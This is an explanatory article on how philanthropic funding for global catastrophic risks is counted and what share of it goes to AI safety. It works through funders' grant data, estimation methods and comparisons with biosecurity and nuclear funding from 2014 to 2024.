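# Annual philanthropic spending on global catastrophic risks and AI's share of it

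## What is counted, and how the totals are made

A global catastrophic risk (GCR) is a risk of serious harm to people across the world, such as a severe pandemic, nuclear war or loss of control over advanced AI. Private donors and foundations pay for some of the work to reduce these risks, including scientific research, policy advice and training for people who want to join the field. No official body adds up what they give. The yearly totals come from grant databases, funders' statements and volunteers' spreadsheets. Most of the people who compile these totals belong to effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to direct money and careers to where they do the most good.

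The totals usually cover AI, biosecurity and nuclear weapons, plus work that spans several risks. Coefficient Giving, the field's largest funder, says in *Global Catastrophic Risks Opportunities*, a page about one of its funds, that it focuses mainly on risks from advanced AI and bioengineering. "AI safety funding" means money for reducing severe risks from advanced AI. It can include technical research, governance (work on laws, standards and company policies) and training, but what counts varies between estimates.

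A philanthropic total excludes government budgets and companies' own spending, partly because donors want to know how much other donors already give, and partly because AI companies do not publish what they spend on safety. *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation* (Stephen McAleese, last updated January 2025) therefore relies on a guess for company spending. It multiplies the likely size of the safety teams at four companies by a typical salary, doubles the result to cover other costs, and gets $32 million a year, with a range of $19 million to $54 million.

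Totals for philanthropic spending still include some money from governments and AI companies. McAleese's total for 2024, $111.2 million, includes $10 million from the US National Science Foundation and $9.9 million in grants from OpenAI. A reader's table for the same year came to $189 million, partly because the reader added $30 million for AI companies and $20 million for a UK government taskforce.

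### The main funders

Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a digest that the grantmaking platform Manifund updates regularly, profiles most of the funders that matter for AI. The names that recur in the totals are these:

- Coefficient Giving, which went by the name Open Philanthropy until November 2025, gets most of its money from Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna through their foundation, Good Ventures.
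- The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) has organised grant rounds since 2019, mainly with money from the Skype engineer Jaan Tallinn.
- Longview Philanthropy advises major donors and runs its own funds, including one for AI and one for nuclear weapons policy.
- Macroscopic, a Swiss nonprofit, pays for work on AI misuse, AI welfare and cooperation between AI systems, as well as for other causes.
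- The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) made small grants, many of them to individuals, from 2017 until it closed in August 2026.
- The AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund (AISTOF) pools money from several donors for time-sensitive grants.
- Schmidt Sciences, the science foundation of Eric and Wendy Schmidt, supports academic research, some of it on AI safety.
- The Future of Life Institute is a nonprofit that makes grants out of a very large cryptocurrency gift from 2021.
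- The FTX Future Fund gave money for a few months in 2022, until the cryptocurrency exchange behind it went bankrupt.
- The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit with a large stake in OpenAI, began work on AI safety grants in 2026.

### Counting from the funders or from the recipients

AI Impacts' *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* (2017), an early count, measured the field by its funding because funding is easier to assess than research output or the number of people working in it, and a little more objective. Even so, people can calculate total funding in two quite different ways.

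Most estimates are made by downloading each funder's list of grants and adding up those in the right field and year. This is quick, since a few lists cover most of the known money, but it misses every donor who publishes nothing.

The alternative is to add up the yearly income of every organisation that works on the risks. This method includes money from small and anonymous donors, and it avoids counting a dollar twice if the total covers only the organisations that finally spend the money. But charities publish accounts late, many work on several causes, and someone has to decide which ones to count.

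*Historical EA funding data* (2025), by Jacco Rubens, combines the public grant lists of several funders. One commenter thought it plausible that most of the money reaching EA charities came from grantmakers whom nobody counts, and suggested starting from the charities instead. Someone who had compiled earlier versions of the same data replied that getting figures for nearly all the relevant charities had proved much harder than expected. Recent totals therefore mostly start from funders' lists, and any errors or omissions in those lists carry over into the totals.

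### Commitments and yearly payments

Funders often promise several years of money at once. Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (September 2026) announced a $68 million grant over three years to Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress. A total based on commitments includes all $68 million in 2026, while one based on payments includes about $23 million in each of the three years, assuming equal instalments.

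The choice of basis also changes how fast the field seems to grow. Coefficient Giving describes the grant as more than double its support for Epoch over the previous four years, so that earlier support came to less than $34 million, or under $8.5 million a year. On a payments basis, Epoch's yearly support rises to at least 2.7 times its old average, which fits the funder's remark that Epoch is roughly tripling its capacity. On a commitments basis, support in 2026 is at least eight times the old average, and support in 2027 is zero.

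Grant databases generally record commitments, so most totals do too. Good Ventures' *Grants Database* lists the full $25.6 million granted to BlueDot Impact, a training organisation, in a single entry dated June 2025, although according to Manifund the money covers three years. Totals of this kind reflect what funders decided in a year but are a poor guide to what organisations had available to spend, particularly when grants are getting larger and longer.

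### Regranting

Some funders get money from other funders. In 2023 the LTFF gave out $6.67 million, and McAleese notes that it received $3.1 million from Open Philanthropy that year. Adding the two funders' grants together risks counting that $3.1 million twice. To avoid this, Rubens deleted Open Philanthropy grants that also appeared in the records of EA Funds, the LTFF's parent.

Manifund does not remove double-counted grants from its funder table, but says they should not change the big picture. They have little effect on the table's total, but can matter for individual rows. For example, AISTOF made $1.75 million of its 2025 grants through Manifund's platform. That is about 30% of the $5.9 million Manifund reports for itself that year, but very little compared with the hundreds of millions from Coefficient Giving.

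### Grants that appear late or never

Any total depends heavily on Coefficient Giving's grants, so gaps in its database affect the result. According to *Our Process for Publishing Grants*, the funder usually publishes an entry within a few months of making a grant. It sometimes waits for the recipient to make an announcement or groups similar grants into one entry, and it leaves a few grants out entirely.

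Open Philanthropy's *Our process for publishing grant pages*, an older and fuller statement, gives the reasons for withholding grants: recipients' safety, their privacy, and the concern that publicity could help the opponents of people who work on contentious political issues. The last reason probably makes AI policy grants more likely to be missing than grants for laboratory research.

The database has also, by design, generally left out money from donors other than Good Ventures, as the funder's chief executive explained in *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025* (Berger, 2025). Those other donors supplied about 15% of the funds the organisation raised or directed in 2024, across all its causes.

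The public record can lag far behind announcements. As of November 2026, Manifund, which checks the record regularly, could not find three large AI grants that Coefficient Giving had announced: $160 million for Resolution, a new alignment research organisation; more than $70 million for the research lab Redwood Research; and $10 million for a planned institute for mathematicians. These grants total at least $240 million, about as much as the 75 grants that the AI fund did list for 2026, which came to $240.6 million.

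Totals for earlier years also change. Over two weeks, the 2025 total for Coefficient Giving's GCR Opportunities Fund fell from $97.0 million to $85.0 million, and Manifund infers that the funder re-dates or reclassifies some grants after publishing them. Separately, the LTFF's public database lacks about 123 grants worth $4.9 million, out of $35.5 million over the fund's lifetime.

Rubens estimated the 2025 totals by judging how complete each list of grants was and scaling it up. The records of GiveWell, a charity evaluator, looked complete to the end of June, so Rubens doubled the total for those six months. After a commenter pointed out that Open Philanthropy's database might lack as much as half of its 2025 GCR spending, Rubens switched to figures for 2024 and 2025 that allowed for unpublished grants. These figures were more realistic, but Rubens warned that they were no longer comparable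 with those for earlier years.

### The Trace database

Several websites now add up the spending automatically. The *EA Grants Database* (2026) uses a script to collect what the major funders publish, so it omits whatever they leave out.

Manifund's Trace, which opened in August 2026, has a broader scope. Automated programs regularly read most of its sources. Manifund says the sources include funders' grant pages, US charities' tax returns, recipients' own disclosures and an archived copy of the FTX Future Fund's website. Trace also counts money from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, so anyone who wants a total for philanthropy alone has to subtract it. In *Announcing Trace*, Manifund reported $2.8 billion of AI safety funding in more than 4,500 grants. By November the total was $3.5 billion in more than 4,900 grants.

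An AI system assigns most of the cause labels, and Manifund warns that they may be wrong. For funders that do not report their giving, Manifund enters its own best guess and marks it as an estimate. The clearest case is AISTOF, for which Trace has $47 million over all years, only 9% of it in itemised grants.

Trace is also meant to be comprehensive only for AI safety. It includes biosecurity and nuclear grants only where they came with the AI data, so dividing its AI total by its overall total would overstate AI's share.

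### One funder's AI giving, counted seven ways

How broadly "AI safety" is defined can change a total more than any of these errors, as Coefficient Giving's own figures show. Its *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) reported only what the funder's technical AI safety team gave, while its September 2026 post used a broader category. Outsiders have also made their own counts from the public database.

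| Year | Amount | Source | What it includes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $46 million | Coefficient Giving, CEO letter | Grants by the technical AI safety team |
| 2024 | $63.6 million | McAleese | AI safety grants in the public database by January 2025 |
| 2024 | $168 million | Coefficient Giving, September 2026 post | Commitments for technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding |
| 2025 | $157 million | Coefficient Giving, CEO letter | Grants by the technical AI safety team |
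| 2025 | $324.3 million | Manifund | Published grants of the AI fund |
| 2025 | $351 million | Coefficient Giving, September 2026 post | Commitments for technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding |
| 2025 | $409.3 million | Manifund | Published grants of the AI fund and the GCR Opportunities Fund |

The technical team's figures are the lowest because other teams handle governance and fieldbuilding (training people and building up organisations). Much of the fieldbuilding money is listed under headings other than AI. Open Philanthropy's *AI Safety Support — MATS Program 6.0 + 7.0* records $2.4 million in 2024 for a programme that trains AI safety researchers, under the heading "Global Catastrophic Risks Capacity Building". Good Ventures listed the BlueDot grant under "Global Catastrophic Risks". Filtering the database by its AI heading therefore misses both grants.

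Manifund's $409.3 million total includes such grants because it adds the whole GCR Opportunities Fund, but this also brings in some work unrelated to AI. The total still omits any grants the funder has not published. Coefficient Giving says its technical team alone made more than 200 grants in 2025, while Manifund found 189 entries for the entire AI fund. This gap hints at how much might be missing, though grouped entries may explain part of it.

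It is unclear whether the $168 million and $351 million include governance. The label omits the word, and Berger had earlier written of "AI safety, security, and governance" as if they were separate. But the CEO letter counts governance as part of the field of "AI safety and security". The September post also cites the Epoch AI grant as an example of the expansion, and Berger had described Epoch in an account of the governance team's work. If the figures exclude governance, both are too low as totals for AI, by an amount that outsiders cannot work out.

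These two totals are still the best pair for comparing the two years, since the same funder produced both under one label and did not have to rely on its public database. Giving in 2025 was 2.1 times its 2024 level by these totals and 3.4 times by the technical team's figures. Comparing McAleese's $63.6 million with Manifund's $324.3 million gives a fivefold rise, but much of that could come from differences in scope and from late entries.

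### The AI share

The AI share is AI safety funding divided by all GCR funding in the same year:

AI share = AI safety funding ÷ total GCR funding

AI's share of SFF's funding depends on which causes are counted. According to *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* (2025), about $29 million of SFF's $34.33 million went to AI, or roughly 85%. But the remainder includes causes such as fertility and longevity, which are hardly catastrophic risks. If only AI and biosecurity (about $2.5 million) are counted, AI's share is 92%.

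How fieldbuilding is counted matters far more for Coefficient Giving. It gave $30 million to biosecurity in 2024. If all of the $168 million counts as AI, AI's share of AI and biosecurity funding combined is 85%. If only the technical team's $46 million counts and the rest is excluded, the share is 61%. If the rest stays in the total as general GCR work, the share is 23%. For 2025, with $65 million for biosecurity, the same three methods give 84%, 71% and 38%. AI's share therefore either held steady or rose steeply, depending on how the fieldbuilding money is counted.

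The last choice is which donors and grants to count. A narrow count includes only those aimed explicitly at global catastrophes. A wide count adds general philanthropy in the same fields, such as a health foundation's grants for ordinary epidemic preparedness or a peace foundation's grants for arms control. This raises the funding totals for biosecurity and nuclear risk much more than the total for AI safety, so AI's share is lower in a wide count even when the AI total stays the same.

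## 2014 to 2021: the first estimates of AI safety funding

In 2014, two small research groups did nearly all the work on AI safety. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in California, studied the mathematics of making very capable AI safe. The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), at the University of Oxford, studied threats to humanity's long-term future, including AI. Open Philanthropy found in an early review that they were also the largest groups working explicitly on global catastrophic risks, each with a budget of about $1.1 million a year.

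By 2019 AI safety was probably receiving tens of millions of dollars a year, most of it from Open Philanthropy. The exact growth is hard to establish because the early estimates covered different things.

### The first large donors

Interest in AI safety grew after Nick Bostrom, FHI's director, published *Superintelligence* in 2014. The following year Elon Musk gave the Future of Life Institute $10 million to pass on to researchers, and the institute awarded its first grants. MIRI received some of the money, but most of the grants went to university groups. Their projects included proving that AI systems behave as intended, predicting when a neural network is about to make a mistake, and teaching AI systems human values.

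Open Philanthropy, then part of GiveWell, entered the field in the same year. GiveWell's *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence* (2015) listed work that a philanthropist could fund: technical research, work on law, ethics, economics and policy, and education on these subjects. It noted Musk's gift but otherwise found only MIRI, FHI and a couple of newer organisations working in the field. In August 2015, Open Philanthropy made its first grant in the field, adding about $1.2 million to the Future of Life Institute's grant round.

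Open Philanthropy's grants soon became much larger. In March 2017 it promised $30 million over three years to OpenAI, then a nonprofit. Holden Karnofsky, the head of Open Philanthropy, discussed that decision in an interview with 80,000 Hours (2018), a nonprofit that gives career advice, and explained why his organization was trying to build a research field around safe AI.

Jaan Tallinn's giving became more regular over time. According to *Timeline of AI safety*, he financed the grants programme of the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, a nonprofit launched in 2017. That year, several people who had made money from cryptocurrency donated to MIRI.

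SFF began in 2019 and was small at first. It gave about $30 million of its first $53 million for AI safety in 2023. That leaves at most $23 million for 2019 to 2022, or less than $6 million a year on average.

### The count for 2014 to 2017

*Changes in funding in the AI safety field*, the 2017 count, first appeared on the blog of the Centre for Effective Altruism, a charity. The Centre added up the budgets of organisations working explicitly to reduce existential risk (the risk of extinction or a similarly permanent disaster) from superintelligent machines. For organisations that also did other work, it estimated what share of their projects concerned AI safety. It tried to count money in the year the work happened, rather than the year a funder announced the grant.

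The count includes spending by AI companies, so it is not purely philanthropic. The Centre estimated how much time researchers at DeepMind, OpenAI and Google Brain spent on safety, partly by asking them and their colleagues, and assumed that each full-time researcher cost $300,000 a year. Subtracting the companies' estimated spending gives a figure closer to philanthropic funding, although it still includes some university money.

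| Year | Total | Companies | Total without companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | $1.75 million | none | $1.75 million |
| 2015 | $3.28 million | $0.70 million | $2.58 million |
| 2016 | $6.56 million | $1.60 million | $4.96 million |
| 2017 (forecast) | $9.09 million | $2.10 million | $6.99 million |

Spending doubled between 2015 and 2016, rising by $3.28 million. Roughly half of the rise came from the Future of Life Institute's grants. The individual projects in the Centre's data add up to about $1.75 million of spending from these grants in 2016, and none in 2015. Companies accounted for $0.9 million of the rise.

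Growth in company spending is a weaker measure of how much extra work people did. Several researchers moved from nonprofits and universities to DeepMind and OpenAI during this period. The Centre estimated that a researcher who left a lightly funded nonprofit for OpenAI could cost about ten times as much as before, so total spending could rise without anyone new joining the field.

The doubling also depends on when the money is counted. The Centre assumed that recipients spent nothing in 2015, 37% of their grants in 2016, 31% in 2017 and the rest later. If $1.75 million was 37% of the money, the grants were worth about $4.7 million. Counting all of it in 2015, when the institute awarded it, would give about $8.0 million for 2015 and $4.8 million for 2016, a fall of 40% instead of a doubling.

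The figure usually quoted from this count, about $9 million for 2017, is the least reliable of the four. The Centre published this forecast in February 2017 and called its data for that year a very loose guess. The forecast relied on rough assumptions about how fast new research centres could hire and left out the Future of Life Institute's next grant round.

The Centre also gave a second total for 2017, $10.5 million, in a chart. This included $1 million for the Center for Applied Rationality, which teaches reasoning skills and had not yet published its plans for the year. Adding that to the first total of $9.09 million gives $10.09 million, which leaves about $0.4 million unexplained. The published table also appears to swap the 2017 figures for two small categories. It lists $1.10 million for outreach and $0.16 million for ethics, but the individual project budgets add up to the reverse.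 The swap does not affect the total.

### The breakdown for 2019

80,000 Hours' *How are resources in effective altruism allocated across issues?* (2021) is the earliest of these estimates to cover other catastrophic risks alongside AI. It estimates how the effective altruism movement's money and people were divided among causes in 2019. Its author made most of the estimates in early 2020 and described them as extremely rough.

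80,000 Hours started with Open Philanthropy's grants database. Since many of the grants last three years or more, it averaged the grants made from 2017 to 2019 instead of using 2019 alone. It then added $30 million a year for other donors to long-term causes and to the EA movement. The $30 million was a guess based on a rough tally of medium-sized donors, and 80,000 Hours divided it among the causes based on its impressions.

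The causes that shared the $30 million received about $120 million in total, so Open Philanthropy supplied about three quarters of their funding. The proportion for AI may have been higher or lower, since 80,000 Hours did not publish a split for each cause.

AI received $40 million, biosecurity $41 million and other global catastrophic risks, including extreme climate change, $11 million. AI's share was 43% of the $92 million total and 49% of the funding for AI and biosecurity alone. Some of the $26 million for the EA movement, rationality and research into priorities probably also supported work on these risks. Adding all of it to the total lowers AI's share to 34%.

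These shares are based on a narrow count. 80,000 Hours counted only donors who gave explicitly as part of effective altruism, and left out the Gates Foundation. Including everyone who paid for pandemic prevention or climate change work could have added billions of dollars to the total.

AI's position looks stronger when the count includes labour as well as money. 80,000 Hours used a 2019 survey to estimate where the most committed members of the movement worked, and valued each person's labour at $100,000 a year.

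| Cause | Funding in 2019 | People | Funding plus labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | $40 million | 430 | $83 million |
| Biosecurity | $41 million | 96 | $51 million |
| Other catastrophic risks | $11 million | 239 | $35 million |
| AI's share | 43% | 56% | 49% |

According to 80,000 Hours, the estimated value of labour could be wrong by a factor of ten, so the last column is mostly illustrative. The number of people is more informative. More than four times as many people worked on AI as on biosecurity, with almost the same funding.

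People who worked at EA organisations also wanted AI to get more. In a survey at a 2020 meeting, they said the movement should ideally give 28% of its money and labour to AI, 9% to biosecurity and 4% to other catastrophic risks, which makes AI's share of the three 68%. A high proportion of attendees worked for organisations focused on the long-term future, which may have raised the figure for AI. But similar people were advising donors and running the organisations that applied for grants, so the survey gives some idea of where funding was likely to go.

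### Comparing 2017 with 2019

The increase from $9.09 million in 2017 to $40 million in 2019 is 4.4-fold, or slightly more than a doubling each year. Excluding companies from the 2017 figure makes the increase 5.7-fold. Replacing the 2017 figure with the Centre's higher total of $10.5 million makes it 3.8-fold.

None of these is a reliable growth rate. The 2017 figure is a forecast of organisations' spending from all funding sources. The 2019 figure is an average for 2017 to 2019, based mainly on the grants that one funder promised over those three years. It describes 2018 better than 2019, so the two estimates may be closer to one year apart than two.

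The estimated growth in spending depends partly on how OpenAI is counted. The Centre counted only OpenAI's safety staff, whom it expected to cost $0.45 million in 2017. Open Philanthropy's grant was for OpenAI's general support and averages $10 million a year over three years. If 80,000 Hours left the grant in its data, as its method implies, OpenAI accounts for a quarter of the $40 million. Removing the grant lowers the increase since 2017 from 4.4-fold to 3.3-fold.

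A 2017 total based on commitments would include the full $30 million, more than three times what the Centre expected the entire field to spend that year. Averaging over three years corrects this distortion fairly well when a grant lasts three years and begins early in the period. It works less well for longer grants, because the average still includes money meant for later years.

The estimates also treat policy work differently. The Centre left out near-term AI policy. Open Philanthropy's *Our AI governance grantmaking so far* lists the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a think tank at Georgetown University, among its grantees, although much of the think tank's work concerns present-day technology and national security. Such grants may raise the 2019 figure but have no counterpart in the 2017 one.

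The two estimates are not enough to determine how fast funding grew, but it almost certainly did grow. Even the combination that implies the least growth, with the higher 2017 total and no OpenAI grant in 2019, gives nearly a threefold increase.

### Ord's range for 2020

In *The Precipice* (2020), a book about threats to humanity's future, Toby Ord estimated spending on reducing risks from AI at $10 million to $50 million in 2020. He wanted to contrast this with the billions of dollars spent on making AI more capable, so a rough figure was enough.

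The book is about existential risks, which Ord defines as risks that threaten the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. These include extinction, an unrecoverable collapse of civilisation and a permanent dystopia. A disaster that killed much of the world's population would not qualify if civilisation eventually recovered, so the definition excludes much of the work on global catastrophic risks. It probably excludes less of the work on AI than on pandemics, because many AI safety funders were mainly worried about extinction or permanent loss of control.

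The $40 million estimate from 80,000 Hours falls within Ord's range, but the range is too wide to show whether funding rose or fell between 2019 and 2020. Ord's book also came out in March 2020, before most of that year's grants. Benjamin Hilton, who later wrote 80,000 Hours' guide to AI risk, put 2020 funding at around $50 million, the top of Ord's range.

### Large grants and gifts in 2021

In 2021 Open Philanthropy granted about $11 million over five years to the Center for Human-Compatible AI at the University of California, Berkeley. Spread evenly, the grant provides $2.2 million a year, so a 2021 total that counts the full grant overstates the funding for that year's work by $8.8 million.

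That is a large error for a field of this size. Later grant data suggest that AI safety funding grew by about $13 million a year on average, so a single entry could account for most of a typical year's growth. The Berkeley grant was more than 40 times Open Philanthropy's median AI safety grant of about $257,000.

Large cryptocurrency donations make 2021 even harder to compare with other years. MIRI received $15.6 million from an anonymous donor and $4 million from Vitalik Buterin, a founder of Ethereum, which together came to about 11 times its 2016 budget. The Future of Life Institute received a gift of $665 million, more than 16 times 80,000 Hours' estimate for all AI funding in 2019. A total based on donations received would include the whole gift in 2021, while a total based on grants would include the money only as the institute gave it away.

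## 2022 to 2024: AI compared with biosecurity and nuclear risk

The next large funder, the FTX Future Fund, also got its money from cryptocurrency. It ran from February 2022 until FTX's bankruptcy that November. McAleese estimated from its grants database that it gave about $32 million to AI safety between February and August.

This was a large sum for the field at the time. At that pace, the fund would have given about $64 million in a full year, more than the $46 million Open Philanthropy gave in all of 2023. The fund's grants included $5 million to Ought, a nonprofit building an AI research assistant, and $1.5 million to Lionel Levine at Cornell University for research on the theory of alignment (making AI systems do what people intend).

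Recipients may not have kept all of the $32 million. They had to return many of the payments made in the three months before the bankruptcy, so McAleese left out grants made after 1 August. The fund may also not have paid some of its earlier grants in full.

The collapse also affected funding for other risks. According to Founders Pledge's *Global Catastrophic Nuclear Risk* (2023), a guide from a nonprofit that advises donors, one of the fund's largest grants was partly for nuclear grantmaking. The fund had also planned to give more to work on global catastrophes and conflict between great powers.

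### AI safety funding in 2023 and 2024

McAleese's figures for the three main grantmakers show almost no change in their combined giving between 2023 and 2024.

| Funder | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy | $46.0 million | $63.6 million |
| SFF | $30.0 million | $13.2 million |
| LTFF | $4.3 million | $4.0 million |
| Total | $80.3 million | $80.8 million |

Open Philanthropy's increase of $17.6 million roughly cancelled out SFF's decrease of $16.8 million. Some of SFF's decrease may be due to a difference in scope, since its 2023 figure includes Lightspeed Grants. Tallinn also financed this separate programme, which planned to give away $5 million in its first round. The LTFF had expected to give more than $5 million to AI safety in 2024 but gave about $4 million.

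McAleese's full count for 2024 has six more lines:

| Source | AI safety funding in 2024 |
|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy | $63.6 million |
| SFF | $13.2 million |
| US National Science Foundation | $10.0 million |
| OpenAI's Superalignment Fast Grants | $9.9 million |
| Future of Life Institute | $5.0 million |
| LTFF | $4.0 million |
| AI Safety Fund (Frontier Model Forum) | $3.0 million |
| Manifund | $1.5 million |
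| Other | $1.0 million |
| Total | $111.2 million |

The Future of Life Institute's figure is uncertain, because McAleese estimated it from the grant programmes that the institute had announced.

The table includes government money from the National Science Foundation, company money from OpenAI, and $3 million from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group whose members include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. Removing these three lines, which total $22.9 million, leaves $88.3 million. This also removes a little philanthropic money, since Open Philanthropy supplied $5 million of the $20 million that the National Science Foundation planned to spend over 2023 and 2024.

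Coefficient Giving's own figure for 2024 is much higher than McAleese's, at $168 million, partly because it includes fieldbuilding. Using it in place of the $63.6 million gives a total of $192.7 million:

$88.3 million − $63.6 million + $168 million = $192.7 million

Some of this money may be counted twice. About half of the LTFF's funding has come from Open Philanthropy, so that overlap could be around $2 million. Manifund's figure may also include money from other funders on the list, but it is only $1.5 million.

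The total probably omits more money than it double-counts. McAleese's table does not list Longview Philanthropy, which according to Manifund directed over $60 million in 2025, more than twice its 2024 figure. Longview therefore probably gave a little under $30 million across all causes in 2024, and some of that went to AI.

Founders Pledge's *New research and recommendations on Advanced AI* (2024) argued that donors should give still more because companies were racing to build powerful systems while governments lacked the resources and expertise to respond. It recommended four groups whose work covered technical safety research, government capacity, coordination between major players and society's resilience.

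### Biosecurity philanthropy

Coefficient Giving's $30 million for 2024 is either most of the field's philanthropic funding or a small part of it, depending on what counts as biosecurity.

The most detailed estimate comes from a researcher under contract to Open Philanthropy, who published it on the EA Forum in 2024. The researcher counted work to prevent disease outbreaks or limit their effects, including vaccine development, disease surveillance and research on antimicrobial resistance. The researcher meant to exclude general work on malaria and tuberculosis, but probably counted some of it as part of foundations' broader programmes on infectious disease.

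The researcher found funders by searching the web for about twenty topics, such as influenza and bioweapons, together with words such as "grant" and "foundation", and filled gaps using some recipients' donor lists. They then used annual reports and grant databases to make low and high estimates of each foundation's yearly biosecurity giving, and usually averaged the two.

| Funder | Low | High | Average |
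|---|---|---|---|
| Wellcome Trust | $374 million | $374 million | $374 million |
| Gates Foundation | $194 million | $462 million | $328 million |
| CEPI, which funds vaccine development | $27 million | $327 million | $177 million |
| Novo Nordisk Foundation | $17 million | $202 million | $109 million |
| Open Philanthropy | $30 million | $30 million | $30 million |
| Effective Giving | $10 million | $10 million | $10 million |
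| SFF | $1.7 million | $1.7 million | $1.7 million |
| Founders Pledge | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |

The foundations' combined spending was between $780 million and $1.6 billion, with a midpoint of about $1.2 billion. The four largest account for more than 80% of that midpoint. CEPI's range is wide partly because some of its money may come from the Gates Foundation, and the low estimate excludes all the money that might be counted twice.

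As a check, the researcher made a second estimate from total health spending. Foundations seemed to spend about $130 billion a year on public health. If 1% of that went to biosecurity, it would be $1.3 billion. The researcher treated this as an upper limit, averaged it with the $780 million lower limit, and settled on about $1 billion a year.

This total is very approximate. The researcher spent no more than 40 hours on the project and was about 70% confident that the figures were right to within a factor of two or three. Uncertainty about what counts as biosecurity widened that to a factor of about five.

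A reader later found that the researcher had mistaken a five-year US budget request of $88.2 billion for one year's spending. The corrected figure for US government spending in 2023 is $24.3 billion. The researcher also came to see the $100 billion estimate for all governments as an upper limit, and thought the real figure could be half that or less.

The correction also weakens the case for the philanthropic total, because the assumption that 1% of health spending goes to biosecurity came partly from the mistaken US figure. If the true proportion is 0.5%, the check gives $650 million, which is below the lower limit from the foundation-by-foundation count. A total near $1 billion is still plausible because that count does not depend on government budgets, but the check no longer offers much support for it.

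EA funders supply only a small part of the money. The last four funders in the table give a total of $42.7 million, or 4.3% of $1 billion, which matches the researcher's estimate of roughly 4%. But in reply to a reader, the researcher agreed, without much confidence, that EA funders probably provide more than 80% of philanthropic money for work aimed at the worst pandemics. If so, the total for that work is less than about $53 million.

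Ruhl's *Global Catastrophic Biological Risks*, another Founders Pledge guide, describes the same imbalance. Governments and traditional philanthropists spend billions on public health and health security but neglect the most dangerous threats, such as engineered pandemics.

### Nuclear philanthropy and MacArthur's exit

Nuclear risk has an older group of funders, most of them outside effective altruism. The MacArthur Foundation was the largest for many years. It made nearly 2,000 grants worth about $550 million, according to its *Four Decades in Pursuit of a More Peaceful World*.

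The best data come from the Peace and Security Funders Group, a network of foundations that tracks its field's grants. The forecasting question *What will be the level of philanthropic funding for nuclear issues* lists yearly totals from the group's funding map:

| Year | Nuclear philanthropy |
|---|---|
| 2016 | $45.9 million |
| 2017 | $72.9 million |
| 2018 | $83.7 million |
| 2019 | $49.8 million |
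| 2020 | $33.5 million |
| 2021 | $27.2 million |

These totals include foundations that work on peace and security in general. According to Carnegie Corporation, one of the largest funders, the group's index for 2018 recorded roughly $240 million for the whole field. Nuclear issues therefore received about a third.

Funding fell by two thirds between 2018 and 2021. Part of the fall may reflect the timing of large multiyear grants, and the latest totals may have been incomplete when the question was written. But funding was apparently declining before MacArthur left.

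The MacArthur Foundation announced in 2021 that it would stop funding nuclear work after a final set of grants. These totalled over $30 million for 2020 to 2023, according to *Nuclear Challenges Capstone's Final Grantees*. The loss of this funding was serious for organisations that had few other large donors.

Estimates of the resulting gap range from $5 million to $15 million a year. In *The Changing Landscape of Nuclear Security Philanthropy*, Toma (2022) used the funders group's data to estimate that nuclear work received about $47 million a year, including $15 million from MacArthur. Longview was planning to give about $10 million a year through a new nuclear programme, so Toma expected a net loss of $5 million, leaving $42 million. An earlier rough calculation by Founders Pledge put the gap at more than $7 million.

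After FTX collapsed, Founders Pledge became more pessimistic. Its 2023 guide subtracted MacArthur's $15 million, a 32% cut that left about $30 million a year. Toma's figure is higher, at $42 million, mostly because it includes planned grants from Longview, a new donor, which the guide left out.

MacArthur estimated that it had supplied about 45% of philanthropic funding for civil society groups working on nuclear issues, mainly in the United States, compared with 32% in Toma's figures. The two percentages may cover different sets of organisations.

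The Founders Pledge guide also examined what the remaining money paid for. It argued that the largest nuclear wars would be disproportionately worse than smaller ones, because they could disrupt the climate, cause mass starvation and perhaps bring down civilisation. It found that donors had severely neglected ways to stop a war from escalating after the first nuclear weapon is used.

In 2025, Founders Pledge and Longview started the Consortium to Reduce Nuclear Dangers to pool donors' money. According to Founders Pledge's *GCR Fund Impact Report* (2025), they did so because most promising nuclear projects needed more money than a single funder could provide. Founders Pledge's fund for all global catastrophic risks gave only $1.67 million that year.

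### Unofficial diplomacy

Some work, such as unofficial or "Track II" diplomacy, applies to more than one risk. Academics, former officials and other experts from rival countries meet to discuss problems their governments may find hard to raise. Founders Pledge's *Carnegie-Tsinghua Center for Global Policy* reports that American foundations had recently given less than $4 million a year to Track II diplomacy.

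Founders Pledge's *Theories of Change for Track II Diplomacy* puts the usual cost of a Track II session at $100,000 to $300,000, so this $4 million would cover 13 to 40 sessions a year.

Founders Pledge has supported talks between American and Chinese experts about AI, nuclear weapons and the use of AI to create biological threats. The last could count as either AI safety or biosecurity, but the sums are so small that classifying them differently would hardly change AI's share.

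### AI's share in 2024

AI received about 79% of GCR funding in 2024 on a narrow count and 16% on a wide one.

| | Narrow count | Wide count |
|---|---|---|
| AI safety | $192.7 million | $192.7 million |
| Biosecurity | $42.7 million | $1,000 million |
| Nuclear risk | $10 million | $42 million |
| Total | $245.4 million | $1,234.7 million |
| AI's share | 79% | 16% |

The narrow biosecurity figure covers the four EA funders. For nuclear risk, the narrow figure is the $10 million a year that Longview planned to give, since Longview focuses on global catastrophes. The wide figure is Toma's $42 million, which includes Longview's money.

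Some of these inputs are not actual 2024 spending. The biosecurity estimates mostly draw on grants and annual reports from after 2020, and the nuclear figures are projections from 2022. The $168 million AI total includes all of Coefficient Giving's fieldbuilding money, some of which may support work on other risks.

The narrow share depends most on the figure for Coefficient Giving. With McAleese's lower figure for that funder, AI funding is $88.3 million and its share falls from 79% to 63%. Adding $20 million to AI for the missing Longview money, about the most Longview could have given after its planned nuclear grants, raises the share only from 79% to 80%.

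Biosecurity is the main uncertainty in the wide count. The researcher was about 70% confident that philanthropic spending on biosecurity was between $500 million and $2 billion. AI's share is 26% at the lower end of that range and 9% at the upper end. The nuclear figure has almost no effect, since replacing $42 million with the $27.2 million recorded for 2021 leaves AI's share at 16%.

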